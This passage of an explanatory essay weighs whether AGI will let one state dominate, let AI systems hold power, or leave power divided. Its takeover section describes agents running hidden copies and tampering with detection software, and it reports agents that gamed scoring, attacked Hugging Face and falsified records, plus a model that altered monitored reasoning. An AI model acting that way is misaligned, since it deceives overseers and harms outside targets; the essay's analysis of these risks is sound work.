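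The calculation also shows that if the follower goes through the same acceleration six months later, the gap is largest while the leader is improving fastest and shrinks when the leader slows down. Supporters of the argument often leave this out. Suppose the leader's AI doubled every month for a year and then hit some limit. It would be 64 times ahead for the second half of that year, but the follower would reach the same limit six months after the leader. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to use it before then to stop the follower's program or build up something that lasts longer, such as wealth.

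### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Economic growth might give a state such an advantage without a war. The United States produces roughly 26% of the world's output at market exchange rates. If its economy grew 30% a year while the rest of the world's grew 3%, it would produce half of the world's output after four and a half years and 90% after about 14. Over those 14 years, the rest of the world's output would still have risen by about half, while American output would have risen almost fortyfold.

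How long a leader growing 30% a year would take to reach 90% of world output depends on how fast the rest of the world grows. If the rest grew 10% a year by copying the leader, it would take about 19 years, and if the rest grew 20%, it would take about 40. No large economy has sustained 30% growth, and China averaged about a third of that during its boom.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by the same Tom Davidson, examines whether such a gap could open up. He starts from the idea that after AGI a country could turn its output directly into more labor, by building more computers and robots. Output would then create more workers, who would create more output. In his simplest model, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, which gives the equation

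Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the economy's starting output, k is a constant and t is time. An economy twice as large grows twice as fast, so an initial lead keeps widening. Under ordinary growth, by contrast, two economies growing at the same rate keep the same relative size forever. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth very much.

If other countries trade freely with each other, they form one large economy, so a country with 25% of world output would be competing against a bloc with 75%. The leader would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share, because Britain's share of the world economy rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. (He is presumably multiplying the ratio of American to foreign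 output by eight, since a 25% share can't rise eightfold.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips, for example, require machines and materials from several countries. Davidson replies that a leader could separate from the others gradually, or even accept a large temporary loss of output, because it would soon recover if its economy were doubling every year. This is plausible for a country that already has a big lead, but it would be hard to ask voters to accept such a loss at the beginning.

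Davidson takes most seriously the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. They could take apart its robots, steal its secrets and train their own models on the output of its AI. American companies would also have strong reasons to help them. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so an American AI company could make a lot of money by telling German workers how to build robots in German factories. Those robots could then build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that made America richer.

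Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try. He leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to stop any such attempt.

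One reader disputed the point about copying in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*. The reader argued that if AIs did all the sensitive research inside a data center, no human employee would know the secrets or be able to leak them. Even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could then outgrow everyone else unless other countries attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a good reply about spying on laboratories but a much less convincing one about products, because a customer can study a robot regardless of who designed it.

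Space might make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country far ahead could claim most of the energy in the solar system before others caught up. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of the world's output could take much more than 60% of the new resources.

Davidson also asks whether a single company could do all this. It might acquire $1 trillion of self-copying machines, while the rest of the world had about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the machines doubled every month, they would be worth $512 trillion after nine months. But he originally estimated that, soon after AGI, physical capital would take about a year to double, which would give the company's rivals and its own government much more time to react. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible than he did then.

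Sytsma tested similar ideas by simulating a leader and a follower. In the simulation, better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. He gave the leader a head start of three to 24 months and drew most of the other settings at random from wide ranges. In about 20% of the runs, the two economies tended back toward parity. In 39% to 62%, depending on the head start and how fast investment responded, the leader's income was at least a hundred times the follower's within 20 years. A hundredfold gap after 20 years corresponds to almost the same difference in growth rates as in the example of 30% against 3%.

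Those percentages are a poor guide to what is likely to happen. Of the runs that produced a hundredfold gap, 96% had an intelligence explosion, which in the model means that a technological lead makes itself grow. The setting that controls this was drawn uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and every value above zero produces an explosion, so about five-eighths of the runs had one from the start. Sytsma warns against treating the results as forecasts and notes that the model assumes AI can fully replace human labor and stays under control.

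His results on timing are more informative. In some runs, the follower did nothing until the leader was five times richer, then tried to restrict the leader's AI and hardware. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only about 12% of cases with one. A government that waits for clear evidence of an explosion might therefore act too late to have much effect.

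### A race with three outcomes

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a December paper by Amadori and his co-authors, considers how states would behave if they believed all this. They assume that no international agreement prevents dangerous AI development, and that once AI does most AI research, a state's strength depends almost entirely on how good its best system is at that research. They also assume that the leader's advantage then grows until it becomes decisive. The superpowers would race, and the race would have one of three outcomes:

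- One superpower gains permanent dominance over all the others.
- A superpower that is falling behind attacks the leader's AI program and starts a major war.
- People lose control of the AI, which leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

The risk of war depends largely on whether the states that are behind can tell how close the leader is to superintelligence. If AI progress is easy to predict, or the leader fails to hide its program, they will realize that they are about to lose everything and have one last chance to act. If the leader can conceal its progress, the race is more likely to continue until one state builds superintelligence. The outcome then depends on whether that state can control its own system. Secrecy would reduce the danger of an attack, but it would make it harder for other countries to check that the winner's AI was safe.

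The authors think that smaller countries could do little. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could withhold chips or the equipment for making them, but the superpowers would probably build their own supply chains within "a handful of years". This seems to understate these countries' importance, because a delay of several years would give them enormous leverage in a race where a few months might be decisive. A country could instead ally itself with one superpower and hope that it wins, which the authors call the "Vassal's Wager". The superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a war, and even then it would be free to ignore its ally's sovereignty.

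The model's three outcomes follow fairly directly from its assumptions, so it is only as reliable as those assumptions. Its authors accept that if progress levels off before AI can automate AI research, no single factor would determine the result and prediction would be much harder. Other researchers reject the assumption that states will race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to show that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests if the expected harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence outweighs the benefits of supremacy.

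Even then, an agreement could fail. A column in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, describes two of the difficult cases. In the first, both states would rather pause, but each fears that the other will cheat. In the second, the leader pauses and the laggard takes the chance to catch up. The result also depends on what governments think the winner will gain, because a government that expects the winner to get everything will accept more danger to win. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, by the RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026), treats the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage as a security risk in its own right, because it drives an all-out race.

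### Whether research can speed up enough

There is good evidence that AI is taking over part of AI research. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The shorter doubling time METR found also suggests that progress has accelerated. But companies were also spending far more on AI over the same period, so automation may not fully explain the acceleration.

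Besides writing code, AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips and time. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and programming and the other half waiting for experiments. If AI made the thinking and programming instant, the project would finish in half the time, and making the AI better at those tasks would not speed it up further. If a country had a million automated researchers and a fixed supply of chips, most of the researchers would be waiting for chips to run their experiments.

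Supporters of the argument reply that better researchers need fewer experiments, because they choose more promising ones and learn more from small models, and that they also find ways to get more out of each chip. Eth and Davidson estimate a three- to sixfold speedup. This is much lower than the number of extra researchers would suggest, but a speedup of that size would still make a six-month lead in software worth a factor of 8 to 64.

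Amadori and colleagues report that supporters also expect AI to design better chips and help produce them faster. Those gains would probably come later, since a semiconductor plant takes two and a half to six and a half years to build, according to estimates Sytsma uses. An intelligence explosion lasting only a year or two would have to run mostly on chips from existing factories.

Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, expect AI capability to follow an S-shaped curve, growing quickly at first and then more slowly as a country runs short of chips, electricity, water and skilled workers. Rivals could worsen the shortages by attacking data centers or supply lines. But the curve is a hypothesis, and their model leaves out improvements in training efficiency, which would drive an intelligence explosion in software. The curve is therefore weak evidence against such an explosion.

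A shortage of chips also doesn't necessarily help the country that is behind. If progress depends on experiments, the country with more chips can run more experiments. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Limited compute might slow an intelligence explosion but make America's lead harder to overcome.

### Getting from better models to military power

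Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but he calls Amodei's claim about military domination "more asserted than demonstrated". A country can lead in the best models, in cyberattack or defense, in robotics, or in how widely its factories use AI, and different countries may lead in each. He argues that to show a lead is dangerous, one has to say what it would let one side do to the other. The advantage would have to work outside a benchmark, defeat the other side's countermeasures, be available at scale and last beyond the next model release.

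Better AI models don't produce drones by themselves. Someone has to mine the minerals, make the motors and batteries, train the units and move everything to where the fighting is. America's trouble getting magnets in 2025, when Chinese export controls cut off supplies, shows how a country with excellent designs could still be unable to build them.

It also means that Amodei's example fits China better than the United States. China already has a very large drone industry, so if it gained the best AI it would have both the software and the factories. If the United States gained the best AI, it would still have to build factories or rely on its allies' factories. One can therefore accept Amodei's warning about a Chinese lead without believing that an American lead would let the United States dominate China.

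The best replies to Bauschard name a specific weapon. Amadori and colleagues list possibilities that include missile defenses, new biological weapons, coordinated drone swarms and systems that make battlefield information unreliable. The hardest for Bauschard to answer is a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to retaliate, because it needs hardly any new factories. He grants that China would have a serious strategic advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure and the United States could not detect, counter or recover from the attacks.

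The disagreement is about how far attack could get ahead of defense, and for how long. Anthropic's Mythos model has found software flaws that the best human experts missed, which makes a sudden advantage for the attacker easier to imagine. But the defender would have AI too, even if it was six months older, and could use it to find and repair many of the same flaws. Important military systems can also run on separate networks or fall back on manual control. An attacker would have to get through nearly all of these defenses at once, since a nuclear power with even a few working missiles left could still do terrible damage.

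The attacker would also need to know beforehand that its plan would work. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* argues that deep uncertainty about AI's capabilities and military uses is likely to persist, which makes a bid for global dominance risky. No government can rehearse a disarming strike on the real target. A superintelligence might estimate the chances much better than human generals, but the country's leaders would then have to accept its estimate on trust. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make factories, alliances and armies irrelevant.

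## The view that AI systems themselves will hold the power

The argument that the first state with superintelligence will dominate depends on that state controlling what it has built. Many AI researchers doubt that it will. If they are right, being first would give the state no lasting advantage.

The idea that AI systems themselves will hold power has moved from philosophy into ordinary policy work. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 300 publications and sorted the claims about AGI's effect on world politics into two themes: a change in economic growth and military strength, and a shift of power to individuals or AI systems.

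AI systems with goals of their own might seize power, or people might keep handing work and decisions over to them until humans had little say. A safeguard against a seizure of power might do nothing to stop this gradual loss of control.

### How a takeover could happen

Paul Christiano helped invent the standard method of training AI models with human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a lecture in November, he defined an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth, as people do today (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). In that situation, anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military.

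The argument that AI systems themselves could hold the power has four premises. The first is that companies will build AI agents that are better than people at most things, including long-term planning. People who expect a state to dominate through superintelligence already accept this premise.

Next, some of these agents will have goals that nobody chose. Developers train a model by rewarding it for certain behavior, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. A programming agent rewarded whenever its code passes a test may learn to get code past tests by any available means. Good behavior doesn't show that an agent has the intended goals, because very different goals can produce it. An agent that aims to help people and one that aims to win their approval will act alike until the second can win approval without helping. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by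 Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, adds that frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result.

The argument also requires that such agents will seek power. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money and computers, and with nobody able to switch the agent off. Rendall and his co-authors compare this to the realist theory of international relations, in which states want power whatever their other aims. The AI wouldn't need to be conscious or hate anyone. They quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who pointed out that a person building a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without having anything against ants.

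Finally, the agents have to succeed. They might copy themselves onto other computers, break into important systems, persuade people to help them, or offer their services to a weak government that wanted more power. They could also start inside an AI company, where they might run hidden copies of themselves on its computers, tamper with the software meant to detect them, and influence the training of newer models. If the company then gave those models more of its work, and governments and armies came to rely on them, the agents might control the systems people would need to stop them, and shutting them down would require finding every copy.

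A takeover needs all four premises to hold. If each has an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of a takeover is about 41%. If each has a 50% chance, it is about 6%. People who have read the same evidence can therefore disagree moderately about each premise and reach very different estimates of the overall chance. The calculation also treats takeover as a single event, but companies will build many systems, and each could make an attempt. However, a clumsy early attempt might frighten governments into acting before a competent one.

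### Why a race would make it more likely

In October 2026, Rendall and his co-authors argued that racing to superintelligence would expose the United States to defeat by China, war, and loss of control. These three dangers are similar to the three outcomes in the model by Amadori and his co-authors.

Earlier arms races also risked defeat and war, but AI could make war harder to avoid. Governments short of time might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was a step in that direction. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis expecting to win.

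Loss of control has no precedent in those arms races. Rendall and his co-authors point out that an escaped superintelligence could itself dominate all states, including the United States and China, in place of a country with a decisive strategic advantage. One of the two countries might still be richer than the other, but neither could enforce a decision that conflicted with the AI's goals.

People who hold this view think a race between the United States and China makes it more likely that AI systems will take power, because building AGI safely takes longer than building it carelessly. A company in a hurry will spend less time and money on safety research, and the two countries will find it harder to cooperate on such research. The least careful developer may then decide the outcome for everyone. If ten developers each build a superintelligence, and each independently has a 5% chance of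 losing control, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. This example probably assumes too many developers, since few companies are near the frontier. It may also overstate how independent their risks are, because they all use similar training methods and could make the same mistake.

Hendrycks and his co-authors fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind a rival. They compare this to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". But an official who reasons this way must believe losing to the rival would be worse than losing to the AI. If an escaped superintelligence would be equally bad for everyone, a country gains nothing by being the one that releases it.

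Aschenbrenner drew the opposite conclusion from the same danger. He argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to improve safety, for example by pausing for a few months while researchers studied a troubling system. This is sensible, but the country would have to know how large its lead was, notice that something was wrong, and be willing to stop. Rendall and his co-authors reply that the Trump administration wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would have the right goals.

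They see more hope in sharing safety research, since no state benefits when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent the unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Those locks didn't make the weapons more powerful, but a method that makes AI follow instructions reliably would also make it more useful to an army, so governments might hesitate to share it.

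### Losing control without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control permanently even if no AI ever rebelled and AI capability never increased suddenly. In their view, economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because these systems cannot run without people. Even a dictator needs workers, soldiers and police. If AI could do all of that work, people would lose most of their leverage.

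About 60% of American GDP goes to labor, and consumers account for roughly 70% of spending. People earn money by working and then spend it, so companies have good reason to make what people want. As AI gets better and cheaper, companies that insist on human workers and human decisions will lose business to companies that don't. Young people will stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which will give employers even more reason to use AI. Income will then flow to whoever owns or controls the AI.

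People might not notice a problem for a long time. Suppose consumer spending doubled while the economy grew tenfold. Consumers would be twice as rich, but their share of spending would have fallen from 70% to 14%, and companies would mostly serve other customers. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities.

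Culture has a similar safeguard. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend content and talk with people could keep spreading an idea whether or not it was good for anyone. People would also get more of their news, advice and friendship from AI. Kulveit and colleagues compare the milder form of this future to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, which are in some ways more productive than ever but have little influence over the countries around them.

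A state needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, and they can refuse. Governments that get most of their money from oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies and equipped with automated police would be in a similar position, and could probably stop a revolution before it began. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing ones meant.

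Norway is one exception to the comparison with oil states. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can survive oil wealth. But Norway still taxes its citizens and needs them as workers, soldiers and judges. No government has yet been able to do without its people in all these ways, so what would happen then is unknown.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would only move the problem, because people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Voters who asked the state to protect them from manipulative AI content would give it more control over what they read and hear. International rivalry makes restraint harder, since a country that kept people in charge of its defense and economic planning might fall behind one that didn't. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody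 has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process. Making each AI system obey its designers wouldn't be enough, because systems that each did exactly what their owners asked could together produce a result nobody wanted.

A successful takeover would leave one AI system or an alliance of them dominant, but gradual disempowerment could end with no dominant power. Millions of AI systems might run competing companies and ministries, with none able to overrule the rest. The United States and China might still be rivals, with automated factories and armies on both sides. An analyst could still compare their GDPs to judge which country was ahead, but would learn very little about how much power the American or Chinese people had.

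### Evidence from current systems

The best evidence for the takeover argument is an incident from July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software, and intended to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

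A mistake in the test made many of the agents' tasks impossible. They worked together on ways to fool the scoring software, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that software worked. Some agents risked their own scores by running experiments to get information for the group. The agents also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained some falsification, all of it on a small scale.

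Several parts of the takeover argument are visible here. The agents pursued a goal in a way nobody wanted, acquired access that would help them, and tried to hide what they had done. They also recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway, without anyone at OpenAI having asked them to cooperate.

OpenAI's agents were still only trying to get a good score. According to the summary accompanying Christiano's lectures, the incident unfolded much as a takeover attempt would, except that the agents didn't see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Those exceptions are very large, because an agent that cheats on a test might never want anything that lasts beyond the test. The incident cannot show how likely more capable agents are to develop such an aim. It also reveals little about whether they could defeat a government that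 was trying to stop them, since OpenAI's agents were attacking a company that wasn't expecting them.

The investigation had limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could redact their report. They said OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyze it, and they said these agents were often unreliable.

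Companies could catch incidents like this earlier if they could see what their agents were doing. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute defines "monitorability" as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. Companies commonly have one AI model monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning it writes down as it works. On December 2, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The underlying problem is that "Alignment is not solved", as the institute's summary, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), states.

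Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in OpenAI's tests, its GPT-6 Astra model followed instructions to alter its written reasoning in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. Astra sometimes wrote much less reasoning when OpenAI told it that the reasoning was being monitored.

A model that is harder to monitor isn't necessarily more dangerous. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra produced about half as many serious warning signs of misalignment as its predecessor. The British institute found the opposite trend in simulated hacking tasks, where Astra completed attacks on outside targets in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These attacks became substantially less frequent when researchers stated the limits of the task more explicitly, so unclear instructions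 probably caused some of them.

The halving of warning signs is good news if researchers can trust their monitoring, but otherwise it might partly mean that they are missing more of them. Worse monitoring makes a clean record weaker evidence of safety, though not evidence of danger.

### What experts and forecasters expect

The largest survey of AI researchers, from 2023, covered 2,778 people. One question asked how likely it was that future advances in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 people answered, with a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high numbers.

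The question had no time limit, and it covered both AI takeovers and disasters that people cause with AI. The researchers also asked about extinction in several other ways. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as human extinction. On a narrower question, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, according to Rendall and his co-authors. A system can seek power without getting it, so that figure is not an estimate of the chance of a takeover.

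Estimates depend heavily on who is asked. When researchers put almost the same question about extinction and disempowerment to the audience of a public event at Harvard, the mean estimate before the event was 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most, and AI had also advanced considerably since 2023.

Newer surveys have tried to include people with a record of good predictions. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 people, some of them experts in particular risks and others "superforecasters", who had done unusually well at predicting world events. The median expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later compared the two groups on 38 questions whose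 outcomes were known by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall, so their record so far gives little reason to prefer either estimate.

The institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings about superintelligence from the heads of AI companies. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. AI agents at OpenAI solved one in September 2026. This suggests that the panel may have underestimated the speed of progress, though a single early success doesn't refute a 60% forecast.

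The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* introduces a later round, in which the institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that killed more than 10% of the world's population. That outcome is easier to judge after the fact than "disempowerment", but the question does not cover a takeover without mass deaths or most forms of gradual disempowerment.

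Christiano said in his November lecture that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He declined to give a single number because there is no model or comparable class of past events from which to calculate one. He thought the odds would be roughly even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped the actual risk would be much lower because companies would not move that fast, but he still considered it exceptionally high.

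He had been more specific in September. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that he then put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. Those numbers imply that the yearly risk rises to about 6% in the second and third years. A 15% chance of losing control of the world is high, but people who heard only the November statement might have guessed a much larger figure.

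Other prominent researchers give similar estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction was "a not unreasonable estimate", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization.

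All of these numbers are personal judgments. Christiano changed one of his within two months, raising the chance of a sustained acceleration in AI progress from a half to about two-thirds, with low confidence. He also complained that AI companies hold the most important data. He said three METR researchers had spent weeks at Anthropic and reached a conclusion similar to his about acceleration, but could not publish their results. Outsiders cannot easily check a forecast that rests on such evidence. Infobae mentions Gizmodo's observation that urgency helps some AI safety organizations raise money, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider only that.

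### Reasons to expect that people will keep control

Some skeptics doubt that AI will ever get far enough ahead of people to take over. Rendall and his co-authors disagree with the philosopher David Thorstad, but they list his *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) among what may be the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion. Thorstad points out that good ideas get harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also observes that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady improvement in performance, for instance at chess or weather forecasting. He thinks a self-improving AI would face the same difficulties, so anyone who predicts an explosion needs much better evidence than its supporters have offered.

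His argument applies most strongly to the version of takeover in which one system leaps ahead within months. AI has been improving faster recently, but a few fast years don't show that the acceleration will last through the many rounds of self-improvement that an explosion requires. Takeover doesn't need an explosion, though, because large numbers of agents that were somewhat better than people and ran much of the world's software could be dangerous enough. Gradual disempowerment doesn't need one either. Slower progress would give people time to discover bad goals in weaker systems and correct them.

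The political scientist James Fearon objects to the idea of superintelligence itself, asking how anyone can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot conceive of. Rendall and his co-authors answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, and observe that nobody could have imagined viruses before modern medicine. That is a fair reply to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it doesn't show how likely the danger is. If we cannot picture what a superintelligence would do, we should also distrust detailed accounts of how it would win.

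Other skeptics expect ordinary institutions to keep AI under control. Companies lose customers when their products misbehave, courts can hold them liable, and governments can inspect data centers or shut them down. Sayash Kapoor and his co-authors, for example, expect people and organizations to set the pace of AI's effects. OpenAI's response to the July incident gives this view some support. The company let outside investigators read more than a thousand transcripts, though it did so by choice and after the attack. Regulators would also have to act while each government worried about falling behind the other, and they might need AI's help to understand the systems they were regulating.

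Skeptics can also answer the gradual argument by pointing to retired people, who do little paid work yet are wealthy and politically powerful in many democracies because they own property and vote. Everybody might live like that if the law continued to treat AI as property owned by people. But today's pensioners rely on human judges, police officers and officials who expect to retire one day too, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world in which machines also do those jobs.

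*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI would also weaken economies and governments. Advanced AI needs chip factories, power stations and investors, and a serious economic or political crisis could cut off all of them. Such a crisis would give people a chance to take back the work they had handed over to AI, if enough of them still knew how to do it.

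## The view that power will stay divided

People who expect superintelligence to decide which power dominates disagree about whether that power will be a state or the AI itself. Many scholars of international relations doubt that any single power will dominate, even if they think AI is very important. They argue that a country needs many years to turn a new technology into wealth and military strength, which gives its rivals time to respond. They also argue that even a much richer and better-armed country cannot safely conquer one with nuclear weapons.

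Some governments and companies want power to stay divided and are working toward that. According to a summary of Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, middle powers that want to stay independent of both superpowers and technology companies that want open markets see AI as a path to a multipolar world. According to the same summary, nobody in the race has a clear idea of what winning would look like.

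### Who gained from earlier technologies

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studied how three industrial revolutions changed the ranking of the great powers. According to the Elliott School's summary of his book, *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he investigated why some states were better than others at adopting new technologies on a large scale. His focus differs from a common explanation, in which a country invents a new industry, dominates it while profits are high, and grows rich.

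Ding's theory concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the computer, which keep improving for decades and have uses in almost every industry. They add little to national output until hundreds of industries have redesigned their products, rebuilt their workplaces and retrained their staff. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply half the power in American factories until about 1920, partly because owners had to rearrange whole buildings to get the full benefit. Ding argues that over such long periods the advantage goes to the country with the broadest supply of engineers who can adapt the technology to ordinary uses. Having the best inventors matters less, because other countries can learn about an invention long before most of its benefits arrive.

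Ding attributes Britain's strength in the First Industrial Revolution more to the spread of machinery through many industries than to its dominance of the cotton trade, which many historians treat as the source. France had excellent scientists, but Britain had more mechanics who could build, repair and modify machines. This suggests a large supply of practical skill can matter more than first-rate science.

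The United States and Germany both overtook Britain during the Second Industrial Revolution, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Germany led in chemistry and made most of the world's synthetic dyes, yet the American economy became much larger and more productive. Ding attributes this largely to machine tools. American manufacturers used them to make interchangeable parts, first for guns and later for sewing machines, bicycles and cars, and American colleges trained many mechanical engineers. Germany's experience suggests that a country can lead the most scientific industry of its day and still not become the leading economy. But America also had more people and far more land and raw materials, so engineering skill can't be the whole explanation.

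Japan was a challenger that failed. In the late 1980s its companies made about half of the world's semiconductors, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. Instead, Japanese productivity growth slowed in the 1990s, while American companies put computers to use in shops, offices and factories, helped by American universities, which trained many more software engineers than Japan's did. A theory based on leading industries would have predicted a Japanese victory, so this case supports Ding's theory. But Japan's failure has other explanations. The country suffered a financial crash at the start of the 1990s, and it had only half of America's population, so Organski's followers wouldn't have expected it to overtake America either.

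If AI follows the same pattern, a six-month lead in the best models will make little difference to national power, because countries will spend decades learning to use the technology. One country may still gain a lead, as Britain and America did, but that lead would fall far short of domination. Britain was the world's leading industrial economy in the 1850s, yet it fought Russia in the Crimean War alongside French and Ottoman allies.

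Ding's theory also doesn't predict which country will adopt AI best. The Chinese government is relying on adoption too, but Ding has argued elsewhere that China is better at producing innovations than at spreading them.

### Why AGI might turn into power slowly

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar argument about present-day AI. They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend more on how people and organizations change.

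AI can also learn faster from tasks with checkable answers than from the open-ended ones that governments and armies face. A computer can check whether a program passes a test, so an AI system can practice on millions of these problems. Nobody can check this way whether a new military doctrine would work in a war, or whether Congress would accept a change in how the armed forces buy weapons. A country might have AI that solves famous mathematical problems and still take ten years to field a new missile.

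James Fearon gives a military example in a chapter of the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Suppose an AGI devised a brilliant way to make drone swarms work. Even after factories had built the drones, the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use them, and the people involved would have conflicting interests and information they don't share.

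Fearon adds that some of these difficulties are beyond any intelligence. By Arrow's theorem, for instance, no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a few modest-looking conditions at once, so a superintelligence couldn't find one. But governments make decisions every day despite this limit, and a dictator who followed his AI's advice could skip much of the bargaining.

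In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, Jacob Stokes assumed that AGI was imminent or already existed and considered how it would affect the US-China rivalry. He concluded that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The state would have to apply it to specific valuable tasks, and do so cost-effectively compared with the alternatives. An AGI that designs factories as well as human engineers adds little to a country's power if running it costs more than employing them.

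Stokes lists five ways AGI could shift power between the United States and China, but there are reasons to doubt that any of them would be enough for either country to dominate.

1. AGI could increase economic growth and productive capacity. But a shortage of chips, electricity or factories might hold growth back, and other countries would grow too if they could buy or copy the technology.
2. It could give one country more influence over what people around the world read and believe. Fearon expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division, and thinks it fanciful that it could quickly get huge majorities to agree. Governments can also block foreign services.
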